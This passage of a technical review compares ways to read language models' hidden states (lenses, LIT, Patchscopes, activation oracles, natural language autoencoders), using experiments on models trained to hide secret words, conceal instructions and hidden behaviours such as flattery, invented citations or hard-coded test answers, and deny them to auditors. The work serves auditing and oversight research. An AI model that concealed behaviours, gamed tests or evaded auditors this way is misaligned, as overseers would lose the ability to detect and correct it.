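Li and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, each as both target and verbalizer. The inputs were short phrases that mention a subject, and the questions were unfinished sentences such as "The official currency of x". As in the original Patchscopes tests, an answer counted if it appeared within 20 generated tokens. The scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15. For each source layer, LIT gave one answer, while Patchscopes again had one attempt per insertion layer (32 for Llama) and was scored correct if any attempt succeeded. The text-only baseline was the same model without fine-tuning, given the phrase and the question.

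| Relation | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country: currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food: country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete: position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete: sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
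| Product: company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star: constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues write that neither verbalizer outperforms the baseline, which is true on average. With Llama, however, LIT was significantly better than the baseline on both athlete relations, by 7 points on position and 8 on sport. These are the two largest sets, with 1,344 and 1,088 questions, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. With Ministral, LIT leads by only 2 points on position and trails the baseline on sport.

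LIT's lead with Llama could come from the answer format. LIT was trained to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer. The lead could also come from something in the hidden states that the baseline did not infer from the text.

Patchscopes did worse than the baseline on every relation, despite its many attempts, and its scores were unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, Patchscopes' average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and its score on athletes' sports reached 0.86, above both LIT and the baseline. Because the way the tests are run can change a score this much, modest differences between Patchscopes and another method mean little.

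The wording of the question mattered too. For the foods, replacing "The birthplace of origin for x" with "The birthplace of x" cut performance by as much as 60%. A leading question could override the hidden states. With the states from the New Zealand coin, LIT answered that the currency "is indeed the Shekel" when the prompt contained an insistent claim that it must be. When the prompt contained only a tentative suggestion of the forint, LIT corrected it to the New Zealand dollar.

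### Rebuilding the input text

A verbalizer could answer these questions by recovering the input text from the hidden states and answering from that text. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained separate models, called inverters, to reproduce a text from its hidden states, using 8.8 million passages from a public collection. They ran the inverters on states from the attribute tests, mostly from layer 15, and gave the reconstructed text to a model with no access to the states.

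When the inverter had the states of all the tokens, it rebuilt the text almost word for word, scoring about 95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs to 100. With a single state, its best score was 13. It kept the type of sentence but lost the names, so "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The inverter filled in a stadium name it had learned in training, much as Pythia completed the last token of "Titanic" with "cloud".

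When the plain model answered from text rebuilt from all of Llama's layer-7 states, it averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. It scored lower than LIT on the two athlete relations where LIT had beaten the baseline, with 0.59 against 0.66 for position and 0.76 against 0.84 for sport. These two scores are identical to the text-only baseline's, as expected, because answering from an almost perfect reconstruction is nearly the same as answering from the original text.

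One result from Ministral counts against the idea that LIT leads on athletes because its answers are brief. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Ministral on LatentQA's questions in text form and had it answer from the rebuilt texts. If practice at short answers explained the lead, this version should have done better than the ordinary one, but it scored 0.40 on athletes' positions and the ordinary one scored 0.55. LIT's small lead there remains unexplained.

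A single state gives a more mixed picture. Text rebuilt by the best inverter, a small model called T5, gave these results with an ordinary Llama answering:

| Relation | Answer from rebuilt text | Patchscopes, all insertion layers | Patchscopes, one source and one insertion layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: currency | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Food: country | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Athlete: position | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
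| Athlete: sport | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Product: company | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Star: constellation | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Inversion did worse than the full version of Patchscopes on the athlete relations and on constellations, but the full version had 32 attempts per state and inversion had one. When Patchscopes also had one attempt, inversion did better on everything except constellations, where both nearly always failed.

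These experiments show that a verbalizer could work by recovering the input, but they can't show that LIT or Patchscopes does. Still, if the states contain the text almost verbatim, and the text is enough to answer the question, a correct answer on an attribute test shows only that the input was still recoverable at that layer, not that the target model had added the currency or the sport to its own representation.

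### Giving the two models different knowledge

The target and the verbalizer had the same knowledge in all of these tests, so a correct answer could have come from either. To find out which model supplied the answer, Li and colleagues invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people but did not fine-tune the verbalizer. The input text was only "My name is" and the person's name. They made three versions of this dataset, which they called PersonaQA.

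In the original version, the attributes match what the name suggests, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. With Llama, LIT named the right country in 72% of cases and the text-only baseline in 36%, an apparent gain from the hidden states. In the shuffled version, Li and colleagues reassigned the attributes at random, so that Aziz comes from France and likes skiing, and LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%.

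They then compared LIT's answers about the shuffled target with the original list. The countries matched in 94% of cases, the music genres in 49% and the board games in 42%. So for Aziz, LIT would nearly always answer Pakistan, although the researchers had trained the target to place him in France. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers rely on their own knowledge of the world. But the target also started out as an ordinary Llama, so it may still have associated the name with Pakistan, and LIT may have read that association from the hidden states. Either way, LIT gave the stereotypical answer instead of the one the target had learned.

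Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled version, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. But it had several attempts at each question, and any correct answer counted. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without any hidden states, and it scored 19% on both. Most of Patchscopes' success there could therefore come from repeated guessing among a small number of well-known sports and games.

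In the third version, everything is made up. One of the people is Thexyx Wyryx, who lives in Lumina, eats Braiseroast, drinks Valley Wine and plays a sport called Prismcourt. Suppose a researcher wants to know this person's favourite food:

1. The target learns the biography during fine-tuning. The verbalizer has never seen the name or the dish.
2. The target processes "My name is Thexyx Wyryx", and the researcher saves its hidden states.
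3. The verbalizer receives the states and completes "The favorite food of x".

"Braiseroast" appears in neither the input text nor the verbalizer's training data, so the verbalizer could only have got it from the hidden states. LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes in this version.

Li and colleagues also reversed the roles. The target was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on the invented world, and the verbalizer was a Llama that had been trained on facts about its inhabitants. The target's states could therefore contain an inhabitant's name but no information about that person's food. LIT still gave the correct food for the invented world in 45% of cases, and Patchscopes did so in 38%. Across the other attributes, the two methods scored between 12% and 50%. A researcher who trusted these descriptions would credit the target with facts that were absent from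 its training. The same problem arises with Alice's country of origin, but here we know that the answers came from the verbalizer.

### How much the failures prove

The reversed test is strong evidence that a verbalizer can supply its own facts, but the zeros on the invented world are weaker evidence that it can't read the target's. Li and colleagues checked that the target had learned the biographies by having it complete sentences such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from", and it was right 50% to 92% of the time, depending on the attribute. But a model that can recall a favourite food when asked may not recall it while reading "My name is Thexyx Wyryx", so the states may have contained little for a verbalizer to find. "Braiseroast" is also hard to write for a model that has never seen the word, even if the state encodes it.

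Another experiment made the task easier by using 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target learned about all of them, and the verbalizer about 160. On the remaining 40, LIT scored between 15% and 33% and Patchscopes between 18% and 47%. A linear probe that read the states directly averaged 25%, so the states held some of the information, though perhaps not much.

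Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a verbalizer has to share the target's training before it works. But the verbalizer had no facts about these 40 people, so its correct answers came either from the states or from guessing among answers it now knew. If all ten answers were equally common, a single guess would be right 10% of the time. The experiment didn't include a run with states from the wrong people, which would have shown how much guessing contributed.

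Questions about the six relations can't show that a description reveals what the target model knows, because an ordinary language model can answer them from the text alone. On PersonaQA, two verbalizers tested on models of 8 billion parameters mostly failed to reveal that knowledge, but this doesn't rule out that a better verbalizer could. Li and colleagues say that verbalization remains promising. They suggest a fairer test, which is to find texts to which the target and the verbalizer respond differently, and see whether the verbalizer's answer changes once it receives the target's states.

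Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded in *Activation Oracles* with a better-trained verbalizer. They accepted part of the criticism. An oracle given the states of a whole text can solve many classification tasks by recovering the text, so they gave more weight to training examples with a single state. They also trained their oracles to predict the words before or after the inserted states, which an oracle can't do by copying the words at those positions.

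Li and colleagues' dataset was not public, so Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people and everyday attributes such as pizza. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training. Often only three to five people shared an attribute, so naming the same food every time would be right in roughly 3% to 5% of cases. The oracles did clearly better, even though the input contained only a name and they had never seen the shuffled facts. This is modest evidence that they read something the target had learned.

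They missed most of it, though. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same targets fell to near chance on yes/no versions of the questions, so the hidden states may not have held the facts in a robust form. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, reached 35%, but different amounts of training gave much the same result for that model, so the broader training doesn't explain that score.

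### Why the objection is weaker for a lens

Li and colleagues don't include the logit lens or tuned lens in their comparisons, but part of their objection would apply fully to both. If a lens ranks "dollar" highly for a phrase about the New Zealand coin, the reader learns nothing that the phrase didn't already imply.

The worry about whose knowledge appears in the output applies much less to the logit lens, which uses only the target model's own parameters. It can measure how closely a hidden state points towards "Pakistan", but it can't separately store the fact that Aziz is a common name there. If "Pakistan" ranks high, either the state points that way or the lens is biased towards that token. A reader can check for that bias by applying the lens to other states.

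The tuned lens does add parameters. Its affine map has about 16.8 million per layer for a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, like Llama 3.1 8B, while the verbalizer has 8 billion in total. Any shortcut the tuned lens learns, such as from a Pakistani-sounding name to "Pakistan", would at least reflect the target model's behavior rather than another model's.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues hints at how the methods compare. The input listed a person's attributes and ended with "Their name is". The target had learned the shuffled facts, while the verbalizer had learned the original ones. With states from the last two layers, the verbalizer produced part of the right name in 14% of cases and the full name in none. At those layers the target was about to write the first name, so the inserted state already indicated it, and Li and colleagues say the logit lens may be the better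 tool for this purpose. The verbalizer produced the full name only when it had learned the same facts as the target, and then in 15% to 19% of cases.

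## Secret words: lens and activation oracle on models trained to hide something

With PersonaQA, it was unclear whether the targets' hidden states held the facts that the verbalizers failed to report. Models that play Taboo avoid much of this problem. In this party game, one player describes a word without saying it and the others guess. A model can't give good hints about a word unless it represents the word in some form. The word also appears nowhere in the prompt, so a text-only baseline has no information from which to infer it.

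### The first Taboo models

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 Taboo models from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Each has its own secret word, a common English noun that fits in one token, such as "smile" or "dance". Another language model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for more. The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints during fine-tuning. When the researchers asked for the word directly, none of the models revealed it.

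To look for the word, Cywiński and colleagues applied the logit lens at layer 32 of 42, where they had often seen secret words appear. They averaged each token's probability over all positions in the model's response, discarded the tokens that the response itself contained, and took the highest averages as guesses. They repeated this for ten prompts per model and compared it with methods that use only text:

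| Method | Correct, over all responses | Correct at least once in ten, over models |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Making the reply begin "My secret word is", after three rounds of hints | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top token | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 35% | 75% |

The lens found words that the models never wrote, which is evidence that the hidden states contained them. The 75% figure is generous, because the lens gets up to 50 guesses per model, five tokens from each of ten responses.

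The guessing model did far better using only the hints, so the text-only objection applies here in a different form. The prompt doesn't contain the secret, but the target's response describes it, and the states come from that response. Unlike the logit lens, an activation oracle could recover the hints from the states and use them to guess the secret, so a fair test of an oracle needs responses that contain no hints.

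### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues build an oracle from a copy of the target model. The oracle's prompt names the layer that the saved states came from, has a placeholder for each state, and ends with a question. For three states from layer 18, it might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds each saved state v to the oracle's own state h at the matching placeholder, which gives

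h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length, so the added vector is always as long as the placeholder's existing state, whatever layer the vector came from. Patchscopes and LIT (Pan and colleagues) replace the placeholder's state instead. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement at this layer, training made the placeholders' own states grow about 100,000-fold, so they switched to addition.

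The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. About 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. Another 336,000, taken from seven existing datasets, are yes/no questions about a text's sentiment, tense, truth and similar properties. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle has to predict the words before or after the inserted states, in web pages and chat conversations. Training takes about ten hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

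The oracle's training states all come from the original model, before it is fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracle is then applied, unchanged, to states from the secret-keeping copy. This addresses whether an answer comes from those states or from what the oracle learned in training. The oracle can name many nouns, but nothing in its training indicates which one a particular Taboo model is hiding.

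The method for training activation oracles is still changing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the system-prompt questions and the word-prediction task. It proposes using better conversations, taking states from several layers at once and inserting them more strongly. It predicts that most further progress will come from improving the word-prediction task.

### Three kinds of secret

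Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a follow-up to the original Taboo work. Each model hides one of three kinds of secret. The new Taboo models hide a word. In the second group, some models answer as though the user were male and others as though the user were female, but all deny knowing the user's gender. The third kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an extra instruction without revealing it. The instruction is written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

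On Taboo, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best other method that reads hidden states, which used the logit lens. On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and a method based on the logit lens scored 52%. On gender, the oracle also beat the best competing method, which used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into learned features. Methods that use only the model's output did better than the oracle on one of the three tasks.

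The Taboo result answers the text-only objection well. The prompts demand the word ("This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?") and the models reply evasively, so the text contains no hints. An oracle that always gave the same word could be right for at most one of the 20 models, or 5%. The oracle was right about 20% of the time, so it still usually failed, but the lens-based method did no better than a fixed guess.

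The lens also did much worse here than in the original work, where it reached 16.5%. Ordinary chat makes up 90% of the new models' training data, which probably weakens the secret word's presence in the hidden states, and the models are no longer composing hints when the researchers read those states.

Some of the difference between 21% and 4% may come from the layer or the pipeline. Karvonen and colleagues took the competing scores from the earlier paper, where auditing agents used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps. For the oracle, they wrote two questions per task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts. They also read states from halfway through the model, while the original Taboo work used the lens about three-quarters of the way through.

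The encoded instructions are weaker evidence because the prompt contains the instruction in a form that ordinary software could decode. Karvonen and colleagues write that the prompt alone reveals none of the secrets, but a text-only baseline with such software would probably score close to 100% here.

This task is still useful for comparing the two formats. The lens-based method came much closer to the oracle here (52% against 59%) than on the one-word secret, even though an instruction takes several words to state and each entry in the lens's list is a single token. This is probably because the model decodes the instruction piece by piece, so different words rank highly at different positions and an auditing agent can assemble the instruction from several lists.

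In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues took models fine-tuned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports and ran them on an unrelated request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. To remove the prompt's content, they subtracted the original model's states for the same words, then gave the differences to the oracle. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had changed.

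The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, which means it typically identified the topic, such as risky finance. The request for a joke didn't mention finance, so the oracle had to get the topic from the differences. The agent did as well with an older method that combines Patchscopes with steering (adding vectors to the model's states to change its output), but that method needs tuning for each task. Agents with no access to hidden states scored only slightly lower, which suggests that someone could learn much the same thing by talking to the model.

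### The same states through a lens and an oracle

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) provide the closest comparison between the two readouts. They trained Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, on five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book). Cooperative models give hints but never say the word. Strict models also learn to refuse attempts to extract it. Each kind has one version trained only on Taboo data and another whose training data is half ordinary conversation.

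They saved the states at layer 18 across each response, under five conditions:

- **Hint:** the user asks for a clue.
- **Demand:** the user tries to extract the word, for example by posing as an administrator.
- **Fixed reply:** the user asks for a hint, but the researchers supply the response, a neutral phrase such as "I understand."
- **Silent thought:** the user asks the model to think about the word without revealing it.
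- **Unrelated request:** the user asks something like "What is 15 times 27?"

A base oracle, trained on the original Qwen3-8B, named the exact word in 93% of hint cases with cooperative models. This result has the same weakness as the original Taboo results, because the response is a hint, and a good reader could guess the word from it.

The fixed reply removes this weakness because the response is the same whatever the secret is. For the cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, the base oracle still named the secret word in 68% of cases. Unrelated requests gave 0%, so the oracle wasn't producing these five words whenever someone asked about a secret. I think the fixed-reply result is the strongest evidence so far that a verbalizer can read something from hidden states that the text does not contain.

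Bersia and Gaintseva also tried the logit lens on layer 18. Applied directly, it mostly showed patterns common to all assistant responses, so they applied it to a difference of averages:

δ = mean(h_fine-tuned) − mean(h_original)

Both averages are over the same set of prompts. Whatever the two models have in common cancels, and δ contains what Taboo training added. Multiplying δ by the output matrix ranks all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly that addition points towards them. For the same cooperative models, the secret word ranked as follows (each word has two tokens, with and without a leading space, and the table gives the better rank):

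| Word | Lens rank, hint | Lens rank, fixed reply | Base oracle, hint | Base oracle, fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf | 3 | 138 | 90% | 34% |
| wave | 4 | 1,815 | 95% | 60% |
| moon | 6 | 2,486 | 94% | 85% |
| flag | 22 | about 21,000 | 96% | 63% |
| book | 965 | about 82,000 | 94% | 98% |

The lens's top ten tokens included three of the five secret words when the model was giving hints, but none when it gave the fixed reply. "Book" ranked about where a random token would, yet the oracle named it almost every time.

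An oracle that gave "book" as its default answer would also score highly on that word, but it would fail on the other four. The base oracle averaged about 60% on those four.

The lens had the advantage of averaging over 200 responses and subtracting the original model, which removes a lot of noise. The oracle had neither. But averaging can also hide a word that stands out at only a few positions, and layer 18 is only halfway through the model. In the original Taboo work, the probability of "smile" peaked at layers 30 to 37 of 42, so the lens might have found more of these words at a later layer. The results show that the oracle decodes layer 18 better than the lens does, which fits the earlier finding that a model's own later layers decode a middle state better than a matrix does.

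### Oracles that learn to leave a word out

The base oracle's training included no states from a Taboo model. Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether an oracle trained on the Taboo model's own states would read them better. They kept the training questions and procedure the same and changed only the model that supplied the states.

The oracles got worse. Averaged over the five words, for cooperative models trained only on Taboo data, the oracles named the secret this often:

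| Condition | Base oracle | Oracle trained on a model with another secret | Oracle trained on a model with the same secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Demand | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Fixed reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Silent thought | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Unrelated request | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all the conditions, but these values match the hint condition alone. They call the effect a concept-specific blind spot. This describes three of the conditions fairly well, since an oracle trained on the "leaf" model loses much more of its ability to report "leaf" than to report "moon". With the fixed reply, nearly all the loss occurs whichever Taboo model supplied the training states, so the blind spot there covers secret words in general.

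The likely cause is the training. If the "leaf" model's states carry a faint trace of "leaf" whatever the text is about, the oracle sees that trace throughout training, but the correct answer hardly ever mentions it. The oracle therefore does best by learning to ignore it. The difference lens gives this some support, ranking "leaf" around 700th even on unrelated requests, compared with about 75,000th by chance. Mixing ordinary conversation into the Taboo model's training made the blind spot much smaller, with recovery from hints falling only from 78% to 66%.

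Three oracles received the same states from a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and their different results help to show that the fault is in the oracle. With hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model lowered "leaf" to 0.011 but "moon" only to 0.239. The oracle trained on the "moon" model lowered "moon" to 0.143 but did not lower "leaf", which was at 0.069.

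Bersia and Gaintseva argue that the missing word is still present inside the oracle. They trained a linear probe on the oracle's own states at layer 33 to identify which of the five words the target was hiding. In the hint condition, the probe was right about 93% of the time, almost the same as for the base oracle. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

This result is weaker than it looks because the training and test examples came from the same few Taboo models, so the probe could have learned to recognise each model by other traces of its fine-tuning. The probe also used averages over the oracle's whole answer. If the oracle's answers for the "leaf" model regularly contain "tree", the probe can learn to associate "tree" with "leaf". On unrelated requests, where the secret word appeared in none of the oracles' answers, the probe was still right more than half the time.

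A different experiment gives better evidence. The researchers switched off the oracle's fine-tuning in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the missing word. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 raised that probability for all five words, by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "flag", it rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. Removing part of the fine-tuning can't add information about which word the target is hiding, so that information must have reached the oracle and then been lost before the answer.

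So a state may still contain something that its description leaves out. The oracle also often gave wrong answers a high probability, so readers couldn't use its confidence to spot them. The base oracle avoids this particular fault, but it requires a version of the model from before it was trained on the secret. If a trait develops during a model's main training, there may be no such version, and an oracle trained on the finished model could learn to ignore the trait because it is always present.

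The logit lens has no training of its own, so it can't learn to omit a word. The tuned lens might learn to, because it is trained to match the target model's final predictions, and a Taboo model's final predictions avoid the secret word.

A readout may also fail to show the secret word simply because the hidden state doesn't contain it. With strict models, the base oracle named the word in about 44% of hint cases. It named the word in 2% of fixed-reply cases when the models had trained only on Taboo data, and almost never when the models were refusing a demand. The difference lens also found nothing useful in those refusals, where it mostly ranked the word in the tens of thousands. A model that refuses every demand may not need to represent the word, so both readouts may be right to show nothing, though these results don't rule out that both missed it.

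### Behaviours that take a sentence to state

A secret word is a convenient test, but auditors usually want to find something more complicated. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that describe it. All of them were then trained not to confess. Half were trained only on examples of evasive replies, while the others were also penalised for confessing.

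The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It chats with the target, writes up to 25,000 tokens, and then lists ten guesses. Another model marks the run as a success if any of the guesses describes the behaviour. In some runs the agent can only chat with the target, and in others it also has one extra tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of target and tool 16 times, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

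Two of the tools, the logit lens and an activation oracle, used states from the same 50 general prompts. The lens read layer 50 of 80 and returned token lists only for positions where its prediction differed strongly from the model's final one. The oracle read layer 40 and generated five descriptions for every token position. The tools therefore differed in layer, selection of positions and amount of text, as well as output format.

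The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The logit lens helped little on any type of target. The oracle was one of the two strongest tools that use hidden states, but it beat chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect would do so on about half of them by chance.

The oracle's clearest success was with the model sceptical of AI regulation, in the version trained on documents and evasive replies. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with the oracle. This target was among the 12 that the researchers used to develop and tune their tools, so the result probably overstates how well the oracle would do on a new model. They also chose this case as an example of a tool that helps.

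No single token could state this behaviour. A lens could rank "regulation" highly, but that wouldn't show that the model is sceptical, or that its scepticism appears when someone mentions a specific law. However, an agent that can question the model may need only the topic to start investigating. When the agent used a sparse autoencoder, the output included features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the same behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. The oracle's sentences were more useful than this list of topics.

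Descriptions didn't help with every complicated behaviour. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. None of the tools that use hidden states helped the agent find this. The 50 prompts were general questions, so the model probably didn't represent the behaviour while processing them. If so, a better verbalizer wouldn't have found it either.

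Tools that worked only with text did best overall. The strongest gave the target many different plain-text openings to continue, without chat formatting, and showed the agent the results. It raised the agent's success rate to 58%. On the AI regulation model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with this tool, one more than with the oracle. Where training had penalised confessions, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average with tools that use hidden states than with chat alone. This resembles the result for the strict Taboo models, where better training against disclosure also made the hidden states harder to read.

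These success rates measure what one agent did with a tool, and an agent can miss useful evidence. For a model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. The agents may also have overlooked clues in the lens lists. Sentences may have an advantage because they leave the agent less to work out.

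The oracle did better than the logit lens on single-word secrets in both Karvonen and colleagues' tests and Bersia and Gaintseva's, even though these secrets should suit the lens best, because a single token can express them. The lens did well mainly when the model was composing hints, and poorly when the reply was neutral or evasive. Its success seems to depend more on whether the model is about to write something related to the secret than on whether the secret fits in one word. Both are problems when the secret is a behaviour, such as scepticism about particular laws, because the model may not be about to write anything on the subject and the token list can at best name the topic.

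## Natural language autoencoders: paragraph-long descriptions of Claude's hidden states

An activation oracle answers questions, so an auditor has to know what to ask. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, describe a hidden state without needing a question. During training, a second model has to rebuild the hidden state from the description, a check that Patchscopes and activation oracles lack.

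### Training a description by rebuilding the state

An NLA consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads z and outputs ĥ, an estimate of h. It has only the target's layers up to the one h came from, followed by a learned affine map.

Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** A fresh copy of the target has never received a middle-layer state as input, and it writes nonsense about one. The researchers therefore cut ordinary texts off at random points and saved the target's state at the last token. They gave each text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write Claude's list from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the list.
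2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes descriptions of a state, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. The smaller the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², the higher the verbalizer's reward. The same descriptions serve as training data for the reconstructor, which learns by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

Claude's lists are guesses because Claude sees the text but not the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases into the descriptions.

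They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always outputting h̄ gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

The warm start alone typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

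### Why a good reconstruction doesn't make the sentences true

The reconstructor never sees h, so whatever it gets right about a particular state must come from the description. A generic paragraph that fitted any text would give an FVE of about 0. A high FVE therefore shows that the descriptions depend on the states, which is part of what the wrong-state control tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works rather than that the descriptions are good.

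The score measures how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, not whether the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the words alone. The claim about softening bad news affects the score only if it changes the rebuilt vector, and a false claim that changed the vector in the same way would score just as well.

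The two models could also develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting where the true content of each state was known, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that real NLAs can do something similar, since one that started from implausible descriptions reconstructed states almost as well as a normal one.

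Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained codes by rewriting them before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so little of the information depends on the exact wording. But these tests would miss a code based on topic. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote about dogs when the text was a baking recipe, the French translation would still be about dogs.

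A high FVE also doesn't show that sentences are better than token lists, because a suitable decoder could rebuild the hidden state almost perfectly from the complete set of logit lens scores. A fairer comparison would train one reconstructor on the lens's top ten tokens and another on descriptions, first of the same length and then at full length.

FVE also doesn't measure how much of the important content a description captures. If the part of the hidden state that encodes a suspicion of being tested accounts for a thousandth of the variance, omitting that suspicion from the description barely lowers FVE.

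### A planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They applied the NLA to the hidden state at the newline ending the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

A token list could also have shown "rabbit", which is a common noun. If either lens had ranked it near the top at the newline, the reader would have had the main clue. It is uncertain whether either would. The next token is "His", so the tuned lens's training does little to make it show a word that comes six words later.

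The description adds that the rabbit belongs to a rhyme or a joke, which a list of tokens wouldn't show. But it wrongly gives "rabbit" as the final token, when the line ends in "grab it", and it includes a line about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. The reader has to work out that the model is planning its last word.

To test whether the description had captured something that affects the output, the researchers edited it:

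1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description.
2. They ran the original and the edited descriptions through the reconstructor, which gave two vectors.
3. They subtracted the first vector from the second. The difference Δ should contain what the edit changed, while most of the reconstructor's errors cancel.
4. They added Δ to the model's own state at the newline, as h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength.
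5. They let the model write the second line.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a success rate of roughly 50%. Some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the vector built from the description can change the rhyme, which an accurate-looking description alone could not show. It is weaker evidence that the NLA had found the plan. The edited description contained both "mouse" and "house", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply have made those words more likely. "House" would be a strange ending to plan for a line about a hungry animal, so its frequency supports this simpler explanation.

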